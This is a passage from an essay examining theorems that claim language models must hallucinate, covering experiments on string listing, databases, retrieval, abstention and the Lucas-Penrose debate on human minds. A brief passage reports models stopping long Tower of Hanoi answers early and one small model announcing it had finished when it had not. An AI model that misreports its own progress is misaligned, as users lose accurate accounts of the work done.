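Between December 2023 and May 2024, Xu and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. In the first experiment, they asked for every string of a given length made from the letters a and b, or from a, b and c. For length 2 and the letters a and b, the answer is aa, ab, ba and bb. Each model had three attempts and passed if any attempt contained all the right strings, with or without repeats, and no others. The prompt told the models to answer directly and not to respond with a script.

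The table gives the greatest length at which each model succeeded. The experiment tested lengths up to 7 with two letters and up to 5 with three.

| Model | Letters a, b | Letters a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 5 |

All five models failed at length 7 with two letters, where the answer has 128 strings and 896 characters. Xu and colleagues present this as confirmation of their theory. With two letters there are 2ⁿ strings of length n, so the time needed to list them grows exponentially. Language models run in polynomial time, so they must fail.

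The theory predicts failure eventually, but not at length 7. An exponential function eventually overtakes any polynomial, but this can happen very late. For example, 2ⁿ doesn't permanently overtake n¹⁰ until n reaches 59. At n = 7, 2ⁿ is 128 and n¹⁰ is more than 282 million. A polynomial-time program could store the 128 strings and print them on request.

The results in the table are evidence against the exponential explanation. GPT-4 Turbo failed to list 128 strings of a's and b's, but it listed all 243 strings of length 5 made from a, b and c, a longer answer of 1,215 characters. It then failed the same task with the letters x, y and z. Xu and colleagues write that the models were "equally poor", whatever their size, but the longest complete list with two letters ranged from 4 strings for Llama 2 to 64 for the two GPT-4 models.

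A simpler explanation is that longer lists give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model got each string right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would produce a perfect list of 128 only about 28% of the time.

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, use the same string-listing task to argue for a stronger claim. A standard language model performs roughly N²·d operations on an input of N tokens (the pieces into which models divide text), where d is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. Sikka and Sikka infer that a model cannot correctly carry out any task that needs more operations than this, and that one model cannot in general check another's work on such tasks.

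But N²·d measures the computation in a single pass, and the model makes another pass for every token it writes. Writing a list of 128 strings takes hundreds of passes. Even one pass takes many operations. Sikka and Sikka measured about 109 billion when Llama 3.2, a small model with three billion parameters, read a prompt of 17 tokens.

One reply is that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, do not escape the limit, partly because their token budget is far too small for many complex tasks. That is true of large enough tasks, but it is equally true of a person with a deadline. Checking an answer can also be easier than finding one. It is easy to confirm that a list contains 128 different strings of seven letters, or to check a proposed solution to many puzzles that take a long time to solve.

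In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues disguised the ordinary order of binary numbers by writing b for 0, a for 1 and $ for "less than". They gave the models a chain of examples, such as b$a and a$ab, and asked whether other statements were true. Some questions only required chaining the examples together (if x$y and y$z, then x$z). Others involved a string that was not in the examples, and a model could also pass these by answering "unknown" every time. Every model failed every version. Theorem 4, which this experiment accompanies, is about an order that the prover builds to contradict one particular model. The experiment used the same familiar order for all five models, so the theorem doesn't explain the failures.

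The third experiment asked for the first, second or fifth character of a string of 16 to 1,024 characters. All five models could find the first character, and all but Llama 2 could find the second. Only Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo could find the fifth, and only in strings of up to 64 characters. Xu and colleagues chose this task because their positive theorem shows that some model can learn it without any errors. These failures were therefore avoidable in theory. They suggest that the models had seen too few examples of counting and indexing, or had not reached the theoretical limits of their abilities.

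### Newer models, with and without code

Small models still struggle with individual characters. *SyntaxBench* (2026) gave models documents of 200 to 500 words and asked for the text at a particular character position. The best result across 11 configurations was 6.75%, from GPT-OSS-20B, and most others scored zero. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested how well models count letters in words, and found that small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma did little better than the 33% expected from random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly gave the same answer, typically 1, whatever the word.

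These are small open models, so their scores don't show what the leading models can do. Ordinary software does these tasks easily, just as it can easily count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", so the theorems don't explain the errors.

Long answers cause trouble for a different reason: a model can lose track of its earlier steps. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt by Qwen3-4B, another small model, at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Seven disks need 127 moves, about as many as the strings in the list that Xu and colleagues' models failed on. Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves, then lost track of where the disks were and put one on top of a smaller one. It eventually announced that it had finished at move 63.

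*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models sometimes stop partway through long lists of Tower of Hanoi moves before reaching their output limit, giving reasons such as "to avoid making this too long". The same models can write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks.

Code makes the string-listing task easy. In an example from *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash used a standard Python function that generates every combination of a set of letters. The same function can list all 128 strings of seven a's and b's in one line of code. Xu and colleagues told their models not to respond with a script, which ruled out the easiest way to get the right answer.

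Code doesn't remove every difficulty, because a model still has to understand the problem. In *CombEval*, Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on counting problems. One was to count the ways to choose five of seven books and arrange them on a shelf, where certain books must be included, two of them must be side by side, and both must be to the left of a third. The strongest models, including GPT-5.5, were well ahead of the rest both with and without Python. But all the models were less accurate on harder problems, such as those with indistinguishable objects or several dependent steps. Some errors came from misreading the constraints or applying the wrong counting principle.

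Exponential growth does become an obstacle on larger tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash used that Python function to look for a 13-letter word with certain letters in fixed places. It tried to generate every way of filling ten positions with the 26 letters of the alphabet, about 141 trillion combinations. The program ran out of memory, and a person working with pencil and paper would not have finished either.

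## Whether databases and search engines fall under the theorems

The triviality objection works only if its examples fall under the theorems. Databases are a doubtful case, because a database that holds nothing on a question normally returns nothing, whereas a chatbot may make something up. Whether the theorems cover databases depends mostly on how a definition of hallucination treats that empty reply.

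### A table with three records

Suppose a small database holds the capitals of France (Paris), Japan (Tokyo) and Kenya (Nairobi), and returns "no record" to every other question.

The substitution test can be applied to a database using the formal definition of Xu and colleagues, which counts any output other than the correct answer f(s) as a hallucination. The database returns a fixed, computable output for every question. If somebody asks for the capital of Peru and the database returns "no record", it has hallucinated, because the correct answer is Lima. Adding a record for Peru fixes that answer, but there are infinitely many possible questions, so the database still gets almost all of them wrong however many records engineers add.

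This result is worse for the database than the theorems' result is for language models. To show that a good learner fails, the prover has to construct facts that contradict it, but the database fails on ordinary geography.

If only a false answer counts as a hallucination, the proof fails at the step where the prover declares some other string correct, because "no record" is not a false statement about the capital of Peru, whatever that capital is. The database can still give a false answer if one of its records is wrong, and a prover who chooses the truth after reading the records can make them wrong, for example by making Lyon the capital of France. But in the setting of Xu and colleagues, the training examples always come from f itself. A database that copies all its records from f never returns a false answer, whatever f is.

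Xu and colleagues come close to this more lenient definition in their discussion, where they write that their conclusion applies only to "useful" models, which must eventually answer some question outside their training data. Such a model may decline any number of questions first, but once it answers an unseen one, the prover can choose a ground truth that makes that answer wrong. The three-record database never answers an unseen question, so on this reading the theorems don't cover it.

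The database therefore supports the triviality objection only if "no record" counts as a hallucination, and few people would call it one. Counting it would mean also counting a language model's "I don't know". Otherwise, a language model could avoid hallucination in the same way, by answering only questions whose answers it has stored.

People want a language model to do more than look up stored records. Bowen Xu gives the example of a system that has the facts 1+1=2 and x*2=x+x. Nobody wants it to reply "I don't know" when asked for 1*2, as a traditional database search would. But going beyond the records can produce errors. Suppose engineers add a rule to the three-record database so that it returns the largest city for any missing country. It now gives the correct capital for Peru but not for Australia, whose capital is Canberra. The prover can defeat this version under either definition,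 because the database gives definite answers to questions it has never seen.

### When a missing record means "no"

Sometimes a missing record is itself an answer. If a name isn't on the passenger list, airline staff conclude that the person has no booking. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption: any fact that the database neither contains nor implies is false. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is merely unknown. (Bowen Xu uses the same two terms for a different question, whether future cases will resemble the training data.)

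*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) describes a software service that may go live if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. It has passed the tests, but the records don't mention approval. Whether it may go live is "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "no" under the closed-world assumption. A compromise, the local closed-world assumption, gives "no" only if someone has declared that the list of services that may go live is complete.

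A closed-world database answers "no" when a fact is missing, so it can return falsehoods even if every record is correct. This happens, for instance, when a manager has granted approval but nobody has entered it yet. The diagonal argument applies to such a database under either definition of hallucination, because "no" is a definite answer and the prover can choose a truth in which some missing fact holds.

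Database designers have ways to limit the problem. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a survey of large machine-readable collections of facts, covers formal statements that the records on a subject are complete. It also explains why open-world collections need explicit negative facts, such as a record that a service is not approved.

### What an abstaining system can cover

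Imamura asks how much a computable system can answer without error if it may abstain. Each question has the form "is x in S?", where S is a set of numbers, and the system replies Yes, No or Abstain. It is sound if it replies Yes only when x is in S and No only when x isn't. It covers a set D if it replies Yes or No about every member of D. A database with correct records is sound but covers only the numbers it has records for.

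The theorem concerns computably inseparable sets. Two sets A and B with no members in common are computably inseparable if no program that always halts answers Yes to every member of A and No to every member of B, even if it may give either answer for anything outside both sets.

In a standard example, A contains every program that prints "No" when run on its own text, and B contains every program that prints "Yes". Suppose a program P always halts, and prints "Yes" for every member of A and "No" for every member of B. Now run P on its own text. If P prints "Yes", it belongs to B, so it should have printed "No". If P prints "No", it belongs to A, so it should have printed "Yes". So no such program exists.

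P might seem able to escape by abstaining when asked about itself. Imamura's argument rules this out:

1. Suppose a computable system is sound on questions about some set S that contains all of A and none of B, and suppose it covers both A and B.
2. It then replies Yes to every member of A and No to every member of B, though it may abstain on everything else.
3. Change every Abstain to No. This makes no difference inside A or B, because the system never abstains there.
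4. The new program always halts and tells A and B apart, which is impossible.

A computable system that always replies and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some member of A or B. In the example, anyone could find the answer for any member of either set by running the program and waiting.

Imamura distinguishes abstaining from never replying. A system allowed to run forever can cover both A and B without error by running each program on its own text and reporting the result, but it never replies about programs that never stop. To guarantee a reply, it needs a time limit, and it then abstains on some programs that would have printed "Yes" or "No" after the limit. For harder pairs, a program could list the members only with the help of an oracle, an outside source assumed to always answer the halting problem correctly. For some of these pairs, even a system allowed to run forever cannot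 cover both sides without error.

Anyone who builds a theorem prover faces the same choice. In a formal system to which Gödel's theorem applies, the provable and refutable sentences are computably inseparable. A prover that searches through all possible proofs in order never gives a false answer and eventually settles every provable or refutable sentence, but it searches forever on the rest. A prover with a time limit also never gives a false answer, and it always stops, but it misses some theorems.

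Some weaker theories avoid this trade-off. Presburger arithmetic, which covers addition of whole numbers but not multiplication, has an algorithm that decides whether any given sentence is true. But the time any such algorithm needs grows at least as fast as 2 to the power 2^(cn), where n is the length of the sentence and c is a positive constant. Xu and colleagues therefore list Presburger arithmetic among the problems on which language models are prone to hallucinate. Even here, a prover with a practical time limit would have to abstain on some long sentences.

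The theorem limits how much a database can cover. A table can store the right answers for any finite part of A and B, but no table, and no program that consults one, can cover all of both. The trade-off is the same for a language model, so the triviality objection is right about this theorem. But a database can handle the trade-off better, because a program can check whether a question is among its records, while a language model has no such list to check.

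### A lookup table that is almost always right

Suzuki and colleagues prove their positive theorem with a lookup table called the Rote Memorizer. It stores every training question with its answer. If a user asks a stored question, it returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns an empty string. It is only a device for the proof, and they don't recommend using it.

They count the empty string as a hallucination unless it is an acceptable answer. The memorizer therefore hallucinates on infinitely many questions under the ground truth in their Theorem 8, which makes every computable model wrong infinitely often. Their Theorem 21 nevertheless guarantees that, for any ground truth, any probability distribution over users' questions, and any small ε_H and ε_T, a memorizer with enough training examples hallucinates on less than a fraction ε_H of users' questions, with probability at least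 1 − ε_T over the training examples. The examples must all be correct and must come at random from the same distribution as users' questions.

The ground truth doesn't have to be computable. The memorizer could be right about nearly every halting question that people ask if somebody gave it the correct answers to store.

Both theorems can be true because a system can be wrong about infinitely many questions that users rarely ask. In the earlier example, users ask s₀ half the time, s₁ a quarter of the time and so on, so the questions from s_m onwards have a total probability of (1/2)^m. If m is large, a memorizer that has stored the answers to the first m questions can be wrong about all the rest and still rarely give a user a wrong answer.

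The diagonal construction allows a memorizer to be right about every question it has stored. The model in place k on the list of all computable models is wrong about question k and every later one, so the memorizer's place must come after all its stored questions. Adding records therefore moves it further down the list, and the questions it must get wrong start later.

The proof also gives the amount of data needed:

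1. Choose a length n such that questions longer than n characters make up less than ε_H/2 of what users ask. Ignore those questions.
2. Among the shorter questions, ignore the rarest ones too, as long as their total probability is below ε_H/2.
3. Let K be the number of possible questions of up to n characters. Each question that remains has a probability of at least ε_H/2K, so the chance that M random examples all miss it is at most e^(−Mε_H/2K).
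4. Add up this chance for all the remaining questions, of which there are at most K, and choose M large enough to bring the sum below ε_T.

This works if M, the number of examples, is greater than (2K/ε_H) ln(K/ε_T), and K grows exponentially with n. If questions use only 26 letters and a space, and almost all of them have at most 20 characters (just enough for "who wrote king lear"), K is about 4 × 10²⁸. Keeping the hallucination rate below 1% with 99% confidence would then require about 6 × 10³² examples. If everyone on Earth wrote one example per second, this would take more than two thousand trillion years.

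Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the number is huge. They also prove that, in the worst case, every training method that can assume nothing about the truth needs an amount of data that grows exponentially in this way. They reply that real language has regularities, which a better learner than the memorizer can use. That is plausible, but their theorem doesn't cover such learners. If nobody knows how long users' questions tend to be, some finite amount of data is still enough, but nobody can say in advance how much.

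If an empty string counts as abstention, the memorizer never hallucinates, and Theorem 21 becomes a result about coverage. The memorizer can answer nearly every question users ask, even though it leaves infinitely many unanswered. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a similar error-free model, which answers a fixed set of questions and replies "I don't know" to the rest.

### What a search engine asserts

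Search engines are a harder case than databases because their output usually isn't an answer. Someone who searches for the capital of Peru gets a list of links with short extracts. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, that list is a hallucination because it isn't the string "Lima". By that standard, search engines hallucinate on almost every query, which is a good reason not to apply the standard to them.

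If only false statements count as hallucinations, whether a search engine hallucinates depends on what its list of results implies. At a minimum, the list implies that these pages are in the engine's index and match the search. This is still true if one of the pages gives the wrong capital for a country. A reply of "no results" implies only that nothing in the index matched, which may be true even if the right page exists elsewhere.

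The prover can't choose f to make a search engine's statements about its index false, because an ordinary program can check whether a page in the index contains a given word. The engine can still be wrong for other reasons, such as a page having changed since the engine last copied it, but those errors have nothing to do with diagonal arguments.

The diagonal argument does apply to the claim that a search engine's first result is the best. The best page depends on what the user wanted, so whichever page the engine puts first, the prover can declare that the user wanted another one. But a poor ranking is a milder failure than a false statement, and the user can often spot it by opening the page.

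Many search engines now print a direct answer above the links, often with the help of a language model. An engine that prints "The capital of Peru is Cusco" has made a false claim about Peru, and the theorems apply to it just as they do to a chatbot.

### Retrieval as an oracle

Engineers often combine search with language models. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which uses them to write its answer. Xu and colleagues write that for models with external knowledge "Theorem 3 is inapplicable", because such models receive information about f from sources other than their training examples.

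This doesn't fit well with Xu and colleagues' view that several models combined are just one larger model, to which Theorem 3 applies. The same reasoning works for a model and a database. If the database's contents are fixed, the model, the search program and the database together form one larger program that gives one answer to each question. The prover can run this program on a question and declare some other answer correct. Calculators and code interpreters, which Xu and colleagues also mention as external tools, are programs too, so adding them makes no difference.

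The proof also covers a database that is updated on a schedule the prover knows. Suppose staff add ten true records every day. These records act as further training examples, and on any given day their number is finite. The prover picks a question whose answer staff haven't yet recorded and makes the system's answer to it wrong.

An oracle for f does defeat the proof. The diagonal construction works because the system answers s_k without access to f(s_k), so the prover can look at the answer and then choose f(s_k). If the system can query an oracle, its answer changes whenever the prover changes f(s_k). The contents of a fixed database, however, would stay the same if f were different. Xu and colleagues' claim about external knowledge is therefore correct only for a source that would be right whatever f was.

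Some real databases resemble oracles on a narrow subject. A shop's price list stays correct as long as staff update it promptly when they change a price, so a chatbot that reads the list can be right about prices whatever they are. The list doesn't help with other questions.

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* treats retrieval as a true oracle. Its "Oracle Escape Theorem" states that there is a ground truth on which every standard language model hallucinates but a model with an oracle never does. The paper calls this an "absolute escape" and offers it as a theory of why retrieval works.

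The proof defines the correct answer to every question as whatever the oracle returns. The model with the oracle sends each question to the oracle and copies the reply, so the model is right by definition. A broken calculator would also be right every time if the correct answer to each sum were defined as whatever it displayed.

The other half of the proof must show that standard models fail. It uses one model and a question about that model's own output, and defines the oracle's reply as the statement that the model's answer is not the answer. This covers only one model, but the theorem requires a single ground truth on which all standard models fail. Giving each model on the list its own question would repair the proof. The repaired theorem would establish that a model with a perfect source can give perfect answers, but whether retrieval is a perfect source is an empirical question.

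The paper's own experiment suggests that a retrieval system is not a perfect oracle. The experiment used invented scientific facts, such as that an element called Aurorium is a superconductor at room temperature, so that the language model, Mistral-7B, could not have learned them in training. With retrieval, the model was about 98.6% accurate over 1,000 queries, while an oracle would have scored 100%. In a test with 15% noise in the data, the retrieval system scored 76.5%.

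They also built a hybrid system that used retrieval at first and then trained the model on the facts users requested often. It was slightly less accurate with clean data, at about 96.5%, but scored 92.3% with the noisy data. They found that the model paid much less attention to the retrieved text after this training, which could not have helped if the source had been an oracle.

Commercial systems can do much worse. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) reports that retrieval raised accuracy from 50.1% to 89.5% in its own tests. It also cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial retrieval tools for legal research hallucinated in 17–33% of cases, despite industry claims that such systems were "hallucination-free". The paper attributes these errors to a failure to distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence that something doesn't exist.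 For example, a model might find no ruling on a point of law and conclude that no court has ruled on it.

Belardinelli and colleagues tested this ability with 320 scenarios like the one about deployment approval. They gave each scenario to six models under the open-world, closed-world and local closed-world assumptions, and the prompt always stated which assumption applied. In 192 of the scenarios, the right answer depended on the assumption. Llama 4 Maverick answered all three versions correctly in 99% of these, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 77% and Llama 4 Scout in 18%.

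Under the local closed-world assumption, DeepSeek V4 Pro made only cautious mistakes. It sometimes answered "unknown" when the records were complete and the right answer was "false", so it lost coverage without saying anything untrue. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small also made the opposite mistake, treating missing facts as false when the records were incomplete. The records contained no errors, and a program produced the answer key by applying the same three assumptions to them.

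## Whether humans fall under the theorems

A database with correct records can avoid false answers by returning "no record" whenever it has no answer stored. People answer many questions whose answers nobody has ever told them, even though they sometimes say "I don't know", so they can't avoid the theorems in the same way. Which theorems apply to people depends on whether the proof constructs a ground truth to contradict a particular reasoner or uses the same ground truth for every reasoner.

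### A truth built against one person

The proof method works on humans whether or not human thought is computable, because the prover doesn't need a program that predicts a person's answers. Suppose the prover asks Maria for the capital of Peru and she says "Lima". The prover then picks a ground truth on which the capital is some other city, which makes her wrong. The method also works if she takes lessons, because the prover can always contradict her on the question after the last one she studied.

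The argument assumes that Maria has a settled answer to each question, but real people are less consistent. She might say "Lima" in the morning and "Cusco" when she is tired. The prover can then choose as the correct answer one that she gives at most half the time, so she is wrong at least half the time.

Whether human learning is computable matters for one part of Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues, the claim that some program could calculate the ground truth. If no program could imitate a particular person, the truth that contradicts that person at every lesson might not be computable either. A non-computable learner could even succeed on every computable truth. If it somehow had the list of all programs that halt on every input, which no program can produce, it could use Gold's method and stop making mistakes after finitely many examples. So for every person, some truth contradicts them, but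 the proof that this truth is computable relies on human learning being computable too.

### A truth that is the same for everyone

The halting problem has the same correct answers for every reasoner. To use Turing's proof against a human, Maria, the prover has to write a program D that predicts whether she will say D halts and then does the opposite. If some program could simulate her brain accurately, D could contain that program, and Maria would be wrong about D or would give no verdict. If no program could, the prover can't write D, and this proof doesn't apply to her.

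Even if Maria's mind could do something that no program does, she might still be very bad at predicting which programs stop. The theorem wouldn't settle whether she could solve the halting problem. The second step of the triviality objection, that people answer questions in the way the proofs require, is therefore secure for the diagonal results, but for results based on the halting problem it depends on an unproved assumption about human minds.

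### Finite lives and finite contexts

A person who answered a question every ten seconds for 16 hours a day over 80 years would give about 168 million answers. A program could store them all in a table and print them, so a person's lifetime answers are computable, however the brain works. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* credits this point to D. Boyer, who used it in 1983 against John Lucas's claim that Gödel's theorem separates minds from machines.

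The point is correct, but very little about minds follows from it. A program can print any record of a thousand coin tosses, yet that doesn't show the coin was following an algorithm. Likewise, a program can print any finite record of Maria's answers, so no such record could show that she isn't a computer.

Language models are finite too. A model that can read at most a million tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can receive about 10 to the power of five million different prompts. A large enough table could in theory hold the right answer to every halting question that fits in a prompt. So the halting theorem doesn't guarantee that such a model will ever be wrong, and the model can't be wrong about infinitely many questions because it can't receive infinitely many. Claims about infinitely many errors apply to an idealised model with unlimited memory and time.

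Lucas replied to Boyer that the issue is what a living person could do, not what that person will have done by the end of their life. That is a reasonable idealisation, but defenders of language models can make it too. If we ask what Maria could answer with unlimited time and paper, we should also ask what a model could answer with unlimited memory. If we count only the answers she will actually give, we should count only the prompts the model can actually read.

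Maria's finite life does settle the doubt about Theorem 3. She will have only finitely many lessons, so the prover can contradict her at every one by choosing finitely many answers, and can set the rest to anything simple. The resulting set of correct answers is always computable.

### Turing's reply and Lucas's argument

Turing (1950), in the paper that introduced the Turing test, discussed a "Mathematical Objection" to the idea that machines could think. Theorems like his own show that, for any given machine, there are yes-or-no questions it will either answer wrongly or never answer. For example, an examiner can describe a second machine, related in a certain way to the first, and ask whether the second will ever answer "Yes" to anything. According to the objection, human minds have no such limitation.

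Turing answered that people who make this objection offer no proof that human minds are free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that showing one machine to be wrong is only a "petty triumph", because a different machine might answer the same question correctly.

The triviality objection resembles Turing's reply but makes a stronger claim. Turing said only that nobody had shown people to be exempt from such limits. A critic who calls a halting-based theorem trivial because it also covers people has to show that it does cover them.

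Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, tried to supply the proof that Turing had found missing:

1. A machine that proves theorems of arithmetic has finitely many starting assumptions and types of operation, so the statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, which amounts to "this sentence is not provable in this system". The machine can't prove it.
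3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind.

An engineer could add the machine's Gödel sentence to its assumptions, but the improved machine would have a new one. Lucas replied to Turing that nobody needs to beat all machines at once. Anyone who thinks the mind is a machine has to specify which one, and Lucas would then find something that machine can't do.

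Lucas's later retrospect, *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), explains why he had not used Turing's theorem, which is easier to prove and applies directly to machines. He wrote that Gödel's theorem "gave me something more". The halting problem shows that a program fails, but not that a person would succeed, whereas Gödel's proof comes with an argument that the unprovable sentence is true. Koellner (2018) describes the same attraction, that people seem able to capture from the outside the truths that a formal system misses.

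The problem is in the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, but Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, notes that the system itself can prove this conditional. The person does better than the machine only by also knowing that the system is consistent. It may be reasonable to claim that knowledge for a short list of familiar axioms. But a system that captured everything a person can work out might be as complicated as a brain, and there is no reason to think anyone could look at it and see that it was consistent.

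The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a related difficulty in 1967, that people might be unable to construct the Gödel sentence of a system that complex. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. Their help might be enough to write the sentence down, but it wouldn't show that the sentence was true.

### Whether people can know that they are consistent

Lucas saw that his argument works only if people are consistent and are entitled to say so. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system of the relevant kind can't prove its own consistency. Lucas replied that this applies to formal proofs inside a system, and that people can give informal arguments from outside it. He also argued that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all.

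Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove its own Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that people don't assert everything, and that they withdraw one of two conflicting claims when they notice the conflict. He called people fallible rather than inconsistent. But people could hold a contradiction that nobody has noticed. Lucas gave the example of the intuitive theory of sets, which seemed like common sense until mathematicians found contradictions in it. Even if we have to assume that we are consistent, the assumption could be false.

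In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1962), C. H. Whiteley called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and objected that its method also works against Lucas. His example is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so he can't consistently assert it. The sentence is therefore true, and everyone except Lucas can say so. The objection doesn't require a program that simulates Lucas, so it would apply to him even if his mind were not computable.

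Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The first version was similar to Lucas's but used Turing's theorem. In part of the second book, he argues for the more careful conclusion that mathematicians don't discover truths by following an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that it never proves anything false. Chalmers agrees with this conclusion, and Penrose (1996) remarks that none of the nine critics he was answering disputed it. But mathematicians might still follow a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound.

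Penrose finds it very implausible that mathematicians rely on an algorithm whose validity they cannot judge. He argues that if the algorithm consisted of axioms and rules, they could inspect each rule and see that it was valid. He also doubts that natural selection could have given our ancestors an algorithm that handles subtle questions about infinite sets, which were no use to them. Chalmers replies that the algorithm might be something like a simulation of a whole brain. Its "rules" would then be too complicated for anyone to judge, even though mathematicians rely on them every day.

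*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, which doesn't need anyone to inspect the algorithm. In Chalmers's simplified version, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures everything I can work out, and that I know this.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound. F′, which is F plus the true statement "I am F", must be sound as well.
3. So I know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
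4. F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence. But since I know that I am F, F′ captures everything I can work out.
5. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture my reasoning after all.

Chalmers thinks the mistake is in the second step, and that the contradiction arises even without F. Suppose a reasoner is certain of its own consistency, and consider a sentence G that is true exactly when the reasoner doesn't believe it. The reasoner can see that believing G would lead it into a contradiction. Since it is certain that it is consistent, it concludes that it doesn't believe G. But G is true in exactly that case, so the reasoner now believes G and has contradicted itself. The argument doesn't assume that the reasoner is a computer. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound, but can't know it with complete certainty.

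Wolfgang Schwarz similarly worries that Penrose's argument assumes we can reason coherently about our own knowledge. The Knower Paradox, which concerns the sentence "I don't know this sentence", is a reason to doubt this. If I know the sentence, it is true, so I don't know it. Therefore I don't know it, so the sentence is true. But now I have proved it, so I do know it.

Penrose replies that such paradoxes disappear if we consider only statements of the form "this particular computation never stops". He imagines a reasoner, B, that asserts exactly the true statements of this form. B can privately believe it is sound without contradiction, because "I am sound" does not have this form and so B cannot assert it.

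This does avoid the paradox. But B is right to trust itself because Penrose defined it as never wrong, and mathematicians have no such guarantee. A mathematician whose reasoning was computable and sound could still correctly believe that it was sound, but couldn't establish this by that same reasoning. So Penrose's argument works only if people know that their reasoning is sound, rather than just correctly assuming it.

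The history of mathematics gives little support for this confidence in mathematicians' reasoning. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake in it until 1890. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his argument concerns an ideal of what they could establish in principle. But an ideal that nobody reaches is poor evidence about the brains of actual mathematicians.

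LaForte, Hayes and Ford (1998), in *Why Gödel's Theorem Cannot Refute Computationalism*, also conclude that Gödel's theorem is compatible with the view that thinking is computation. They say Penrose's arguments depend on switching between precise and imprecise senses of the same terms.

Gödel concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems no human could ever solve. Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and “Absolute” Truth*, describes a well-known weakness in Gödel's argument, which is its assumption that any formal system equivalent to the mind must be consistent. Given that assumption, Gödel's two options match the question of whether the halting-based theorems apply to people quite closely. If the mind is a machine, people have the same kind of blind spot as language models, and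 if it isn't, the theorems may not apply to people.

So far, there is little independent evidence that the mind isn't computable. Penrose suggests that consciousness depends on quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. But critics point out that such effects are hard to sustain in the warm, soft brain, and Chalmers thinks readers who reject the argument from Gödel's theorem have little reason to accept the microtubule theory.

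### Can a system check itself after all?

In *Provability of Consistency*, a survey of recent results, Artemov (2026) challenges the common belief that no formal system can prove its own consistency. His example is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians usually express its consistency as the single sentence "for every x, x is not the code of a proof that 0 = 1". Gödel's second theorem shows that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove this sentence.

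Artemov instead expresses consistency as an infinite series of statements, one for each number: "0 is not the code of a proof that 0 = 1", "1 is not the code of a proof that 0 = 1", and so on. He describes a procedure that proves each statement within Peano arithmetic. Given the code of a proof, the procedure determines how complex the proof's formulas are, defines truth for formulas up to that complexity, and shows that every line of the proof is true by that definition. Since "0 = 1" isn't true, it can't be one of the lines. Peano arithmetic can also prove that this procedure succeeds for every number.

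Artemov concludes that this undercuts Lucas and Penrose, because a machine can verify the consistency of its actual proofs. It does weaken one popular version of their argument, in which machines cannot address their own consistency at all. But Artemov agrees that the machine can't prove the single sentence expressing its consistency, and Lucas's argument depends only on that failure.

Self-checking of this kind also depends on trust. The proof that the procedure succeeds shows that Peano arithmetic can prove each statement in the series, but someone who doubts Peano arithmetic will also doubt what it proves. Artemov gives an example of a worthless procedure that passes the same formal test. If it ever received a real proof that 0 = 1, it would use the contradiction to derive that no such proof existed. He rules this procedure out because no genuine informal argument lies behind it, so a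 person or a machine still has to judge which arguments are genuine.

The better reply to Lucas is still that people don't know that their own reasoning is consistent either. Artemov's result doesn't help people more than it helps machines, since a person who reasons in Peano arithmetic can use the same procedure.

### A program that an accurate system cannot judge

Panigrahy and Sharan make a more modest case for a difference between people and machines, and they prove it. They consider a system A that receives a program and outputs "well-behaved" (the program stops on every input), "not well-behaved" or "don't know". They define three properties:

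- A is accurate if it never makes a false claim. "Don't know" doesn't count as a false claim.
- A is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- A is a human-level reasoning system if it has at least some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

Their theorem is that no system has all three properties. The proof uses a program called Gödel_program, which has a simple version for a system A that always stops and always gives the same output for the same input:

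1. Run A on the text of this program.
2. If A outputs "well-behaved", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, return 0 and stop.

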